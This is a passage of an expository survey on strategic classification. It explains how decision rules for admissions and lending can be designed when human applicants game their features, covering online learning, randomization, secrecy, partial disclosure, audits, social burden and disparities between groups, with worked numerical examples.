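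Ahmadi and colleagues repair the method by accepting a vector when as few as 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining rules accept it, where Δ is the largest number of other vectors that anyone can reach. If the designer wrongly admits someone who presents v, every remaining rule that accepts v would have admitted that person too, so she can eliminate all of those rules. If she wrongly rejects someone, then that person's own vector and the others within reach were each accepted by less than 1/(Δ + 2) of the rules. Less than (Δ + 1)/(Δ + 2) of the rules therefore accept at least one of these vectors, and she can eliminate the rest. Each mistake removes at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining rules, so the number of mistakes is at most of order Δ · ln|H|. With Δ = 10 and a million rules, she makes fewer than 160 mistakes.

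No method that publishes a definite rule each round can avoid the dependence on Δ. In the star, an adversary can choose whom to send after seeing the rule. If the rule accepts an outer vector, he sends an unqualified person who is already there. If it accepts only the centre, he sends an unqualified person who can move to it. If it accepts nothing, he sends a qualified person at the centre. Each mistake eliminates at most one rule, so he can force Δ − 1 mistakes.

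This is a worst case, and a school that chooses among bars on a single score can avoid it. An unqualified applicant who gets in at one bar would also get in at any lower bar, and a qualified applicant who fails at one bar would also fail at any higher bar. So the school can always publish the middle one of its remaining bars and eliminate half of them after a mistake, as it could without gaming.

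The guarantee is weaker if no rule on the list is perfect. When the best rule would make M mistakes, the method of Ahmadi and colleagues makes at most on the order of Δ · M + Δ · ln|H| mistakes, and no method that publishes definite rules can avoid the factor of Δ on M. If each person can reach 50 vectors and the best rule is wrong about 2 per cent of people, the guarantee is empty because it allows the designer to be wrong about everyone.

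A designer can do better by choosing her rule at random, but only if people see the result of the draw before they respond. In the star, suppose she draws one of the Δ rules with equal probability and announces it. A qualified person at the centre can always move to the accepted vector, while an unqualified person at an outer vector is accepted with probability only 1/Δ. If people know only the probabilities, the person at the centre must guess which outer vector will be accepted and will usually be rejected. Raising the probability of acceptance at one outer vector would help the qualified person, but it would help an unqualified person there just as much.

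When the designer announces the draw in advance, Ahmadi and colleagues obtain a Stackelberg regret of order T^(2/3) · (ln|H|)^(1/3) over T rounds if the adversary fixes the sequence of people beforehand, and about T^(3/4) · (ln|H|)^(1/4) if the adversary adapts to the designer's past choices. Both grow more slowly than T, so the average regret goes to zero. Openness about the rule helps the designer here, contrary to the usual case for secrecy. The 2023 results left open how much better a randomised designer could do, and *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) studies such designers further.

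### When each person's reach is unknown

In *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation*, people differ in how far they can move, and the designer does not know anyone's limit. Suppose that each person can reach every point within some personal radius, that the designer has a list of candidate rules, one of which makes no mistakes, and that the designer sees a person's true features before publishing a rule. The designer can then measure the person's distance to the nearest point each remaining rule accepts, and publish the rule with the median distance. If an unqualified person gets in, her radius is at least that distance, so every rule with a shorter distance would also have admitted her. If a qualified person fails to get in, every rule with a longer distance would also have rejected her. Each mistake therefore eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, without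 the designer learning anyone's radius.

This depends on seeing the true features first, because the order of the rules can differ from person to person. It also depends on each person's reach being round. If people can have any set of reachable vectors, the number of mistakes may grow in proportion to the length of the list, even when the designer sees both true and presented features. Suppose each rule accepts a different vector, and an unqualified person can reach all of these except the one that the correct rule accepts. Whichever wrong rule the designer publishes, this person gets in, and the designer learns only that that rule was wrong. With a list of a million rules, she could then make nearly a million mistakes instead of 19.

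| Procedure | What the designer must know or observe | Guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training through the response | A clean, labelled sample, the cost function and the stakes | None in general, since gradient descent may stop at a rule that is only locally best | People do not move as simulated, and the rule may do worse than one that ignores gaming |
| Retraining on presented data | Presented features and true labels under each published rule, but no costs | Convergence to a stable rule near the optimum, if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and people respond mildly | The rule keeps changing, or settles where a better one exists, like the bar of 6 |
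| Learning from one person at a time | Presented features and the true label after each decision, plus either costs of a suitable shape or the manipulation graph | Regret of order √d · n^(3/4) for suitable costs, or at most of order Δ · ln\|H\| mistakes on a known graph if one rule is perfect | Learning takes very many wrong decisions when people can reach many vectors or their reach is unknown |

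## What robustness costs in accuracy, and ways to recover it

A robust rule can still be much less accurate than the best rule for the same features would be if nobody changed them. Accuracy falls because a published rule can make little use of features that predict the label but are easy to change. Researchers have proposed randomized rules, secret rules and audits to recover some of the lost accuracy.

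### An example with two features

Suppose a school knows the number of books in each applicant's home, b, and her exam score, s, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. The two are independent and evenly spread. An applicant is qualified if b + s is at least 1, so books and exam scores are equally good evidence, and half of applicants are qualified. Changing b costs nothing, but raising s costs 10 per unit. With stakes of 2, an applicant gains from raising s only if she raises it by less than 0.2.

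The obvious rule, accepting anyone with b + s of at least 1, is perfectly accurate if nobody responds to it. Once the school publishes the rule, every applicant can present b = 1, and then any exam score is enough. The school admits everyone and is right half the time.

Everyone can present any b, so no published rule can separate two applicants with the same exam score, and the school can only choose a cut-off for s. An applicant with a true score of s is qualified if her b is at least 1 − s, which has probability s, so the school wants to admit applicants with a true score above 0.5. It publishes a minimum of 0.7 because applicants just above 0.5 can reach that.

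This rule is right 75 per cent of the time. It rejects a quarter of the qualified applicants, such as one with b = 0.9 and s = 0.4, and admits an equal number of unqualified ones. If nobody responded, it would be right 71 per cent of the time.

| Cost of raising b | Cost of raising s | Published rule | Accuracy after people respond | Accuracy if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | b + s at least 1 | 50% | 100% |
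| 0 | 10 | s at least 0.7 | 75% | 71% |
| 10 | 10 | b + s at least 1 | 82% | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | b + s at least 1.2 | 100% | 82% |

The last row shows that gaming need not reduce accuracy. If books cost as much to add as exam points, everyone can raise b + s by the same amount, and the school only has to raise its bar to match. Ranking applicants by their cost of reaching the bar then gives the same order as ranking them by qualification. When books are free, the cost ranking depends only on s, while the label depends on b + s. Free books would also do no harm if the label depended only on the exam, because a minimum exam score of 0.7 would then admit exactly the applicants who started above 0.5.

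Between these cases, the loss shrinks as books become more expensive. Suppose b costs 1 per unit, so that a family with no books can still fill its shelves for less than the value of a place. The school can require b = 1 and an exam score of at least 0.65. Families with fewer books must spend more on them, which leaves less for raising the exam score, so the outcome still depends partly on their true b. The rule's accuracy is 77.5 per cent.

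The hybrid classifier of Hardt and colleagues also made some use of cheap features, by mixing in weights learned from the data.

### Giving a feature less weight so that it stays informative

Whether a feature is worth using can depend on how much weight the designer gives it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study decisions that vary by degree, such as the size of a scholarship. The designer sees a number x for each person, such as a test score, and awards

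y = βx + β₀.

She wants y to be as close as possible to η, the score the person would have had without any gaming. Each person also has a gaming ability γ, such as access to test preparation, and presents

x = η + mβγ,

where m measures how easily people in general can manipulate the score. This response follows if adding an amount a to one's score costs a²/(2mγ). The first bit of gaming is then almost free and each further bit costs more, so people stop at a = mβγ. A larger β gives them a reason to go further.

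If everyone had the same γ, the designer could subtract the same amount from every score and lose no accuracy. But γ varies from person to person, so a high score may belong to an able student or to an average one with a good tutor. The more the score counts, the more of its variation comes from tutoring.

Frankel and Kartik give an example in which m is 1, and η and γ are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. The best weight on data from before the rule is 1, because nobody has gamed yet. Once people respond to a weight of β, regressing η on x gives a coefficient of 1/(1 + β²). A designer who keeps retraining can settle only at a weight that equals this coefficient, about 0.68, which is the equivalent of a stable rule in performative prediction. The best weight she could commit to is lower, about 0.59.

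The average squared error has two parts. One is the error that would remain even with the best estimate of η from x, and the other is the extra error from using a worse estimate. The constant β₀ always corrects for the average amount of gaming.

| Weight β | Error left by the best use of x | Extra error from using another weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the score) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 (best commitment) | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
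| 0.68 (where retraining settles) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 (ignore gaming) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

In this example, a designer who ignores gaming does no better than one who ignores the score. The table also shows why 0.68 is too high. At that weight the extra error is zero, its minimum, so a small cut in β barely raises it. The same cut reduces gaming, and the resulting gain in the score's informativeness is large by comparison. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is below every positive weight at which retraining could settle, whatever the correlation between η and γ.

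To keep this gain, the designer has to stay at 0.59 even though a regression on the scores people then present gives 0.74. If she moves to 0.74, people will game more and the data will get worse. A college competing with many others may be unable to hold back, since its own choice hardly affects how much pupils prepare for a test that all the colleges use, and underusing the score only puts it at a disadvantage. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect competitive admissions to be less accurate than a single large college could make them.

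The advice can reverse if the designer values the ability to game the score. The ability to prepare for a test, for instance, may help a student in later courses. In the example, if gaming ability makes up more than about 38 per cent of what the college wants to measure, the college should give the score more weight than retraining would. The theorem also covers only linear rules, and the authors present it as a qualitative lesson.

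For rules with several features, Frankel and Kartik suggest cutting the weight most on the features that are easiest to manipulate. If the length of a borrower's credit history is harder to change than how much of her credit she is using, a credit score should give more weight to the history. In their model, the best weight falls towards zero as manipulation becomes easier, which fits the school's decision to ignore books when they are free.

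### Deciding partly by chance

A designer can also weaken the incentive to game by making acceptance uncertain. In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020), the designer publishes a probability of acceptance for each value of a single feature. People know these probabilities when they respond, but not the result of the draw. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* contrasts this with repeated games in which a designer gains by announcing the draw before people respond.

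In the simplest example, half of a school's applicants have a feature value of 1 and are unqualified, and the other half have a 2 and are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 more than rejection, and moving from 1 to 2 costs 0.5. If the school accepts only 2s, every unqualified applicant moves to 2, so the school accepts everyone and is right half the time. No deterministic rule does better. If the school instead accepts every 2 and a random half of the 1s, moving raises an applicant's chance of acceptance by 0.5, which is worth no more than the move costs, so everyone stays put. The school is then right about all of the qualified applicants and half of the unqualified ones, or 75 per cent overall.

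The same idea works in the example with scores from 0 to 10, where no fixed rule is right more than 50 per cent of the time if raising a score by one point costs only 0.1. The school could instead let the chance of admission rise steadily from 25 per cent at a score of 0 to 75 per cent at a score of 10. Each extra point then adds 5 percentage points to the chance of admission. That is worth 0.1, the same as the point costs, so no applicant gains by raising their score. The school is then right 62.5 per cent of the time.

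When a point costs 1, the case for random admission is different, because a bar of 7 is already perfectly accurate. The school can keep all applicants from raising their scores by letting the chance of admission rise from 0 at a score of 4 to 100 per cent at 6, but accuracy then falls to 95 per cent. Braverman and Garg measure this trade-off by efficiency, a rule's accuracy minus what qualified people spend on manipulation, in units where acceptance is worth 1. The bar of 7 has an efficiency of 0.90, and the sloping rule 0.95.

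They prove that, under certain conditions on costs, some rule with the highest possible efficiency gives nobody a reason to move. The conditions are that costs are never negative, that looking less qualified is free, and that a detour is never cheaper than the direct move. The proof takes any rule f and builds another:

g(x) = max over y of [f(y) − c(x, y)].

Under g, a person who stays at x has the chance of acceptance she would have had under f after moving, minus the cost of the move. Unqualified people are accepted no more often than under f. Qualified people may be accepted less often, but the costs they avoid are at least as large as the drop in their chance of acceptance. The theorem depends on counting those costs in full. In the school example, if the school counts them at less than half their value, the bar of 7 is better again.

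Randomizing a classifier helps less when applicants can change their features for free. An example from Braverman and Garg seems to show otherwise. Applicants are split equally among the values 1, 2 and 3, and only the 1s are unqualified. Moving between 1 and 2 is free, and reaching 3 from either costs 0.9. A fixed rule cannot separate the 1s from the 2s, so it is right at most two-thirds of the time. Their random rule always accepts 3s, never accepts 2s, and accepts 1s with probability 0.1. The 2s move to 3, the 1s stay at 1, and the rule is right about 97 per cent of the time.

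This result depends on an unusual model of how people respond. Braverman and Garg assume that, among the moves that are better than staying put, a person takes the one with the highest chance of acceptance, even if another would leave her better off after costs. An applicant with a 2 can get certain acceptance at a cost of 0.9, or move to 1 at no cost and have a 0.1 chance of acceptance. After costs, both options are worth 0.1. If she maximized her chance of acceptance minus her cost, as most of the field assumes, the result would depend entirely on how she broke this tie. Ties aside, a random rule cannot recover the information that free books provide when applicants behave this way, and accuracy in the two-feature example still cannot exceed 75 per cent.

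Random rules are also hard to stick to. When the chance of admission rises gradually with the score, from 25 to 75 per cent, all applicants present their true scores. The school could then break its promise, admit exactly those with 5 or more, and make no mistakes. Next year's applicants would expect this and inflate their scores. Braverman and Garg prove that, under their conditions on costs, a random rule that is more accurate than every fixed rule always gives the designer an incentive to break the promise in this way. In some places, the law also requires colleges to treat identical applications identically.

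Their alternative is to make the features noisy. Suppose that in the first example the school sees only a test that gives a 2 to every qualified applicant and to half of the unqualified ones, and it accepts everyone who scores a 2. An unqualified applicant already has an even chance of acceptance, so paying 0.5 for certainty gains her nothing. The school's accuracy is again 75 per cent, compared with 50 per cent without the noise. This time the school has no reason to abandon its announced rule, because two-thirds of those who score a 2 are qualified, so accepting them is the right decision. Noise could only reduce accuracy if there were no gaming. A regulator could achieve a similar improvement by limiting the information a college may see.

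### Keeping the rule secret

Secrecy can keep books useful as a feature for a while. If no family knows that the school counts books, the rule "b + s at least 1" classifies every applicant correctly. Suppose a share q of applicants finds out. They all present b = 1 and get in regardless of merit. Half of them are unqualified, so the school's accuracy falls to 1 − q/2, which is better than the robust rule's 75 per cent as long as fewer than half of the applicants know.

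The outcome is different when the school has already allowed for gaming and then hides the rule as an extra precaution. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies this case. Applicants can't see the school's rule f, so they estimate it from the results of people they know and respond to their estimate f̂, while the school still expects them to respond to f. The price of opacity is the school's error when applicants respond to f̂, minus its error if they knew f. If the price is positive, publishing f would reduce the school's error.

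If applicants slightly misjudge a secret classifier, its accuracy can fall sharply. Suppose the school with scores from 0 to 10 sets its bar at 7 but keeps it secret, and applicants conclude that the bar is 6.9. The two bars give different results only for scores between 6.9 and 7, which 1 per cent of applicants have. But applicants between 4.9 and 6.9 now raise their scores to exactly 6.9, so the school rejects every qualified applicant who started below 7, and its accuracy falls from 100 to 80 per cent. If applicants had guessed 7.1 instead, only those between 5 and 5.1 would have given up, and the error would have been 1 per cent.

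Ghalme and colleagues use the term "enlargement set" for the people whose outcome changes when the rule is secret. This set can be much larger than the set on which f and f̂ disagree, because people who game the rule gather at its boundary, where misreading it does the most damage. Ghalme and colleagues show that people in the enlargement set would be accepted under a public rule but are rejected under the secret one. Secrecy harms the qualified people among them, but it corrects an error by rejecting the unqualified ones.

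The price of opacity can therefore be negative. Suppose the school ignores gaming and sets its bar at 5, but applicants believe it is 4.9. Those between 2.9 and 4.9 climb to 4.9 and fail, so the school classifies every applicant correctly, compared with 80 per cent if it had published the bar. This benefit is limited because secrecy can correct only the errors that the public rule would have made. If the enlargement set is more than twice as large as the public rule's error, the new mistakes must outnumber the corrections, and publishing is better.

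In experiments on a large set of loan requests, Ghalme and colleagues also report that secrecy can reduce accuracy quite a lot, and that it disproportionately harms people with few social connections, who have fewer results to learn from. The underlying difficulty is that the designer no longer knows how people will respond. If she could predict f̂, their estimate of her rule, she could choose the rule with their response in mind.

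### Telling people part of the rule

A designer can also truthfully reveal only part of the rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) assume that people start with shared beliefs about which rule the designer uses. The designer then announces a set of rules that must include the real one. People dismiss any rule outside the set, keep the relative odds of those in it, and choose the features that maximize their chance of acceptance minus the cost of changing them. For example, a lender might announce that it ignores collateral, or an employer might tell candidates which topics an interview will cover.

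Suppose the school has a fixed bar of 6, and applicants think it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. If the school doesn't announce the bar, nobody raises their score, because an extra point costs 1 and increases the chance of admission by only 10 percentage points, which is worth 0.2. If the school announces the bar, everyone above 4 reaches it. As before, a bar of 6 is right 90 per cent of the time in both cases.

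Now suppose the school says only that the bar is between 6 and 7. To be safe, applicants aim for 7, which is worthwhile only for those above 5. The school admits exactly those applicants, so its accuracy is 100 per cent. If the school could change its bar, it could get the same result by announcing a bar of 7, so vagueness helps here only because the bar is fixed.

In other cases, partial disclosure beats every public rule. Cohen and colleagues describe a population in which two-thirds of people are qualified, and an unqualified person can pass as qualified for 0.75, when acceptance is worth 1. If the rule is public, all the unqualified people pass as qualified, and the designer is right at most two-thirds of the time. Suppose instead that she accepts those who look qualified, but reveals only that she accepts either them or nobody, and people think these equally likely. Passing as qualified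 is then worth only 0.5, so no unqualified person does it, and she makes no mistakes. Choosing between the two rules by coin toss would also discourage gaming, but it would sometimes reject qualified people.

This is a fragile way to gain accuracy because it depends on people giving serious weight to a rule that the designer does not use. After one round of admissions, they would know that she does accept some applicants. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people form their beliefs by watching how the designer has used the rule in the past. Finding the best announcement is also NP-hard for arbitrary beliefs, even when each person has only a single score. Cohen and colleagues give a formula for beliefs spread evenly over a range, as in the example with the bar of 6.

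### Checking what people present

Audits raise the cost of faking, which the methods so far leave unchanged. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) let the designer choose a linear rule, how often to check each feature, and the penalty for agents caught faking. Some earlier papers also added audits to strategic classification, but mostly to decide which people to inspect, whereas here the designer decides which claims to inspect.

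The running example is a loan applicant who needs one more point to qualify. Acceptance is worth 1 to her, rejection 0, and being caught faking −1, so being caught leaves her 2 worse off than being accepted. The effective cost of each fake is therefore its direct cost plus twice the chance of detection.

| Way to gain the point | Cost | Effective price if the lender checks 5% | Effective price if the lender checks 40% |
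|---|---|---|---|
| Earn more income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Earn a credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fake income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Fake assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

At the lower rate the applicant lies about her assets, and at the higher rate she earns the credential. Faking assets instead of earning the credential saves her 0.4, which Ebrahimi and Franceschetti call the rent of faking. The lender removes this incentive once the chance of detection times 2 is at least 0.4, which means checking 20 per cent of asset claims. It must also check 15 per cent of income claims, or she will fake her income instead.

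Audits can let the school use the number of books again. Suppose families report how many books they own, and the school checks by visiting some of their homes. A family caught lying loses the place, worth 2, and pays a fine of 2. If the school visits half of the homes, a lie gains at most 2 and has an expected penalty of 2, so nobody lies. The school can then publish the rule "b + s at least 1.2" and is right 98 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent when it ignored books. It errs only on qualified applicants with b below 0.2, who would need an exam score above the maximum of 1 to get in.

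The method's main drawback is that audits have to continue even though nobody lies. When people differ in how much being caught would hurt them, a single audit rate deters those with the most to lose first. Deterring the rest may cost more than their gaming does. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti therefore argue that some gaming under the best audit policy does not mean that the audits have failed.

If people can fake several features, the designer can deter them only by blocking all of these options at once. Finding the best combination of features to check is NP-hard when the number of inspections is capped. The problem becomes easy if the designer can buy unlimited inspections at a constant price and cares only about how many people stop gaming.

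These results assume that people know the inspection rates and that a large lie is no easier to detect than a small one. The penalty also needs a legal limit. Applicants respond only to the chance of detection multiplied by what they lose if caught, so the school could raise the fine from 2 to 18 and visit a tenth of the homes instead of half, with the same effect. It would save on visits, but a wrongly accused family would lose 20 instead of 4. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks with severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm prefers frequent checks with milder ones. When that harm is counted, the best level of auditing is the lowest one that deters gaming.

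## What robustness costs qualified people, and which of them pay most

Raising the school's bar from 5 to 7 makes its decisions perfectly accurate but lowers applicants' average payoff by 0.4. Half of that drop comes from unqualified applicants between 3 and 5, who no longer get in. The other half comes from qualified applicants between 5 and 7, who already met the bar of 5. They still get in, but having to reach 7 lowers their payoff by 1 on average.

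### Social burden

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, introduced a measure of this cost. The social burden of a rule f is the lowest cost at which a person could get accepted, averaged over qualified people only:

B(f) = E[min c(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) = +1, given that the person is qualified].

In the school example, a qualified applicant whose score x is below the bar t has a cost of t − x to reach it, and one above the bar has no cost. For bars from 5 to 10, the average cost across all qualified applicants is (t − 5)²/10.

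| Published bar | Accuracy after best responses | Social burden | Share of qualified applicants below the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 90% | 0.1 | 20% |
| 7 | 100% | 0.4 | 40% |

Raising the threshold from 6 to 7 improves accuracy as much as raising it from 5 to 6, but it adds three times as much burden because more qualified people are below the threshold and each is further from it.

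Milli and colleagues set the value of acceptance at 1, so in their units the burden at a bar of 7 would be 0.2. The burden is a fifth of the value of acceptance in either set of units.

Social burden includes the cost of reaching the bar even for qualified people who give up. At a bar of 8 it is 0.9, and 0.5 of that comes from qualified applicants between 5 and 6, who give up because reaching the bar would cost them more than 2. Milli and colleagues doubt that people respond optimally in practice, so they chose a measure that doesn't depend on what people actually do. They leave out unqualified people because acceptance may not be good for them. For example, a borrower who cannot repay a loan may be worse off with it.

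### Why a more accurate rule has a higher burden

Their main theorem covers costs that they call outcome-monotonic. Let ℓ(x) be the outcome likelihood, the probability that a person with features x is qualified. A cost is outcome-monotonic if:

- moving to features with the same or a lower likelihood is free, while moving to a higher likelihood costs something;
- a higher destination costs more to reach from the same starting point;
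- a lower starting point makes the same destination more expensive.

The proof has four steps.

1. As with separable costs, every rule is equivalent to a single bar, here on ℓ. Anyone who moves goes to the lowest likelihood that the rule accepts, τ, so both accuracy and burden depend only on τ.
2. If nobody responded, the best rule would accept people with a likelihood of at least 0.5. Once people respond, this rule also admits some people below 0.5. A lower bar would admit even more of them, so a rule can beat the ordinary one only by having a bar above 0.5.
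3. Raising τ never makes acceptance cheaper for anyone, so the burden cannot fall.
4. If two bars differ in accuracy, some people get in under the lower bar but not under the higher one, and the higher bar is strictly more expensive for them to reach. Milli and colleagues assume that everyone's likelihood is above 0, so some of these people are qualified and the burden strictly rises.

As the bar τ rises, accuracy increases up to the Stackelberg rule and then falls, while the burden on qualified people keeps increasing. Bars above the Stackelberg rule are therefore worse for both the institution and qualified people. In the range from the ordinary rule to the Stackelberg rule, the Stackelberg rule has the highest accuracy and the highest burden.

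The school example does not quite meet the conditions, because every applicant has a likelihood of 0 or 1. Raising the school's bar from 4 to 5 increases accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent while the burden stays at 0. The theorem's conclusion holds from 5 upwards, as the table shows.

A version with less certain labels does meet the conditions. Suppose an applicant's chance of being qualified is a tenth of her score, so that someone with a 3 has a 30 per cent chance. Bars of 5, 6 and 7 then give accuracies of 71, 74 and 75 per cent and burdens of 0.42, 0.72 and 1.14. Raising the bar from 5 to 7 therefore gains the school four percentage points of accuracy but nearly triples the burden. Most of this burden falls on qualified people with low scores, who would give up.

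Outcome-monotonic costs, like separable ones, put everyone in a single order, and the same objection applies to them. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* points out that a student can raise her SAT score with a preparation course but cannot change last year's grades.

The trade-off can disappear without this assumption. Suppose an examination board sends a free certificate to anyone whose true score is at least 5. A school that requires the certificate makes no mistakes, and the requirement puts no burden on qualified applicants. The theorem excludes this case because a score of 5 indicates the same likelihood with or without the certificate, yet an unqualified applicant can reach that score only without it. Accuracy must burden qualified people when unqualified people are kept out only by how far they would have to raise their scores.

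### Milder rules and Nash equilibria

Milli and colleagues argue that most institutions should set a bar between the ordinary rule and the Stackelberg rule. Their example is an aid organisation that uses machine learning to decide where to send help after a disaster. People in need may find it very hard to change their features, so a strict rule would be cruel, but a lenient rule would let others game it and use up scarce supplies.

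They also suggest that a university might drop a test if it costs applicants hundreds of dollars and improves decisions only slightly. A lower bar also makes sense because people take time to learn how a rule works. Self-published romance authors, for instance, used private chat groups to exchange tips on gaming Amazon's recommendations. An institution could start with the ordinary rule and raise its bar gradually as such knowledge spreads.

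A milder bar can also be a Nash equilibrium. The school takes the presented scores as given, so it has no reason to reject the people who climbed to its bar if at least half of them are qualified. At a bar of t, these people have true scores between t − 2 and t, and at least half of them are qualified when t is 6 or more. If t is above 7, some qualified people give up and keep their true scores, and the school would want to lower the bar to admit them. The Nash equilibria are therefore all the bars from 6 to 7.

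Milli and colleagues prove that the equilibria form an interval of this kind, with the Stackelberg rule at the top, if costs are continuous and every likelihood from 0 to 1 occurs in the population. Every other equilibrium in the interval has a lower burden, which they present as another reason to prefer Nash equilibria. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer had already preferred them in 2012, arguing that real people can't respond optimally and that the Stackelberg rule is therefore too cautious.

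This is a limited argument for leniency, because the bar of 7 is also a Nash equilibrium. It explains how a school could keep its bar at 6 without its own data giving it a reason to move, as the data did when the school retrained on presented scores. Whether 6 is better than 7 still depends on how the school weighs a wrong decision against the burden on qualified applicants.

### Two ways for a group to fall behind

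The average burden can hide large differences between groups. Milli and colleagues define the social gap as the burden on qualified people in a disadvantaged group minus the burden on qualified people in an advantaged one. They worry that a large gap will discourage qualified people from applying. Those who get in may remain at a disadvantage, for example because they have student loans to repay.

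The first theorem on groups concerns features. A group is disadvantaged in features if its qualified people tend to look less qualified than the other group's. More precisely, whatever cutoff we choose for the likelihood that someone with given features is qualified, a larger share of the disadvantaged group's qualified people fall below it. This can happen even when both groups contain the same proportion of qualified people. Suppose an employer counts grammatical errors in job applications. Among native speakers, errors are a sign of carelessness. A careful applicant who learned English later may make the same errors, so she looks less qualified than she is.

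When this is the only difference between the groups, the social gap is positive and grows as the bar rises. The reason is easiest to see with a linear cost of α per unit. Raising the bar slightly adds to the costs of every qualified person below it, so a group's burden grows in proportion to the share of its qualified members who are there. If F(τ) is that share, the gap grows at the rate

α · (F(τ) in the disadvantaged group − F(τ) in the advantaged group).

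The theorem also covers other costs, as long as the disadvantage of starting lower doesn't shrink when the bar rises. Suppose qualified applicants from richer families have scores spread evenly from 5 to 10, as before, while those from poorer families have scores spread evenly from 5 to 7.5. At a bar of 6, the burden is 0.1 for the richer group and 0.2 for the poorer group. At a bar of 7, the burdens are 0.4 and 0.8, so the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.4.

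In the second theorem, qualified members of both groups have the same features, but every change costs one group κ times as much, where κ is greater than 1. The social gap is then κ − 1 times the burden on the advantaged group, so it never shrinks as the bar rises. If richer and poorer applicants have the same scores, but each point costs the richer ones 1 and the poorer ones 2, their burdens are again 0.1 and 0.2 at a bar of 6, and 0.4 and 0.8 at a bar of 7.

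Such cost differences need not involve money. Milli and colleagues cite research on universities that let both men and women stop the tenure clock for a year after having a child. The policy widened the gap between men's and women's tenure rates, perhaps because men did more research during the year while women did more of the childcare.

Whether the gap keeps growing depends partly on how we measure it. If we compare qualified people's payoffs instead of their burdens, the gap is still never negative, but it may stop growing, because a person who gives up loses only the value of acceptance, however hard the bar would have been to reach. In the example with different costs, the difference in average payoff is 0.1 at a bar of 6 and 0.2 at every bar of 7 or higher.

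### The credit-score study

Milli and colleagues applied these ideas to 301,536 American credit scores from a 2007 Federal Reserve report, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. They counted borrowers as defaulters if they were at least 90 days late on a debt in the following 18 to 24 months. Lenders typically require a score of 58 on this scale for a prime-rate loan.

Among borrowers who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. At every score, the share of Black repayers who scored at or below it was at least as large as the share of white repayers who did. The probability of repayment also rose with the score, so setting a minimum score works like setting a minimum probability of repayment.

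They then assumed that raising a score has a fixed cost α per point and calculated the social gap between Black and white borrowers at every bar from 0 to 100. The gap grew as the bar rose, and it grew faster when α was larger. They also tried a higher cost per point for Black borrowers, because one way to raise a score is to earn more and pay off debt, and the persistent wage gap suggests that this is harder for Black borrowers. The social gap then grew even faster.

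The difference in scores is an empirical finding. Given that difference, the growth of the gap follows from assuming a linear cost, and doubling α doubles the gap. Nobody measured what it costs people to raise a credit score. Milli and colleagues note that their two theorems do not strictly cover groups that differ in both scores and costs. For linear costs, however, the same reasoning applies, because a higher threshold affects a larger share of the disadvantaged group's qualified members and each of them faces a higher cost per point.

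The study also treats the recorded scores as people's true features, but some of them were probably already the result of gaming. Milli and colleagues observe that creditworthy Americans routinely open credit lines just to improve their scores. If white borrowers found such gaming easier, part of the difference in scores may reflect that advantage.

### Errors that favour the group with lower costs

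*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* examines how unequal costs affect a classifier's decisions. In its model, the designer knows both groups' costs but must publish one rule for everyone, because the law often forbids different standards for protected groups.

Suppose half the applicants at every score are richer and pay 1 to raise their score by a point, and the other half are poorer and pay 2. As in the earlier case where only some applicants could afford a tutor, the ideal bar is 7 for the richer half and 6 for the poorer half.

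| Published bar | Richer applicants wrongly admitted | Qualified poorer applicants wrongly rejected | Error over all applicants | Burden on richer applicants | Burden on poorer applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% of all richer applicants | none | 5% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 6.5 | 5% of all richer applicants | 10% | 5% | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| 7 | none | 20% | 5% | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A bar below 6 or above 7 produces more errors than the nearest bar in the table. Every bar worth considering therefore errs in favor of richer applicants, by admitting unqualified richer applicants, rejecting qualified poorer ones, or both. The paper proves this for any single score where the disadvantaged group always pays at least as much as the other group for the same increase, and where the standard for being qualified is no higher in the disadvantaged group. With linear costs, the result extends to rules that use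 several features.

Every bar in the table gives an error of 5 per cent over all applicants. The paper shows that this tie occurs whenever costs are linear, scores are evenly spread, the groups are the same size, and both kinds of mistake count equally. If each further point costs more than the last, the bar that suits the advantaged group is best. Both groups can then raise their scores less near the top of the scale, so a high bar leaves fewer people in the range where the two groups' outcomes differ. If each further point costs less than the last, the bar that suits the disadvantaged group is best instead.

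With linear costs, then, a school that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer a bar of 6 to a bar of 7, even though 7 rejects a fifth of the qualified poorer applicants. A school that also counts social burden would choose 6, which has the lowest burden for both groups. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Milli and colleagues, which assumes that everyone has the same costs.

### Subsidies that leave applicants worse off

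An obvious remedy is to subsidize disadvantaged people's costs. Suppose the school publishes a bar of 6, then offers to pay half of what poorer applicants spend on raising their scores. Poorer applicants then pay 1 per point, the same as richer applicants, so the school can raise its bar to 7 and make no mistakes.

No applicant gains from this. Qualified poorer applicants still get in, but even with the subsidy, one with a score of 5.5 now pays 1.5 instead of 1, and one with a 6.5 pays 0.5 instead of nothing. Richer applicants with scores between 4 and 5 lose their places, and qualified richer applicants below 7 pay more than before. Only the school can gain, if it values the extra accuracy more than the money it spends.

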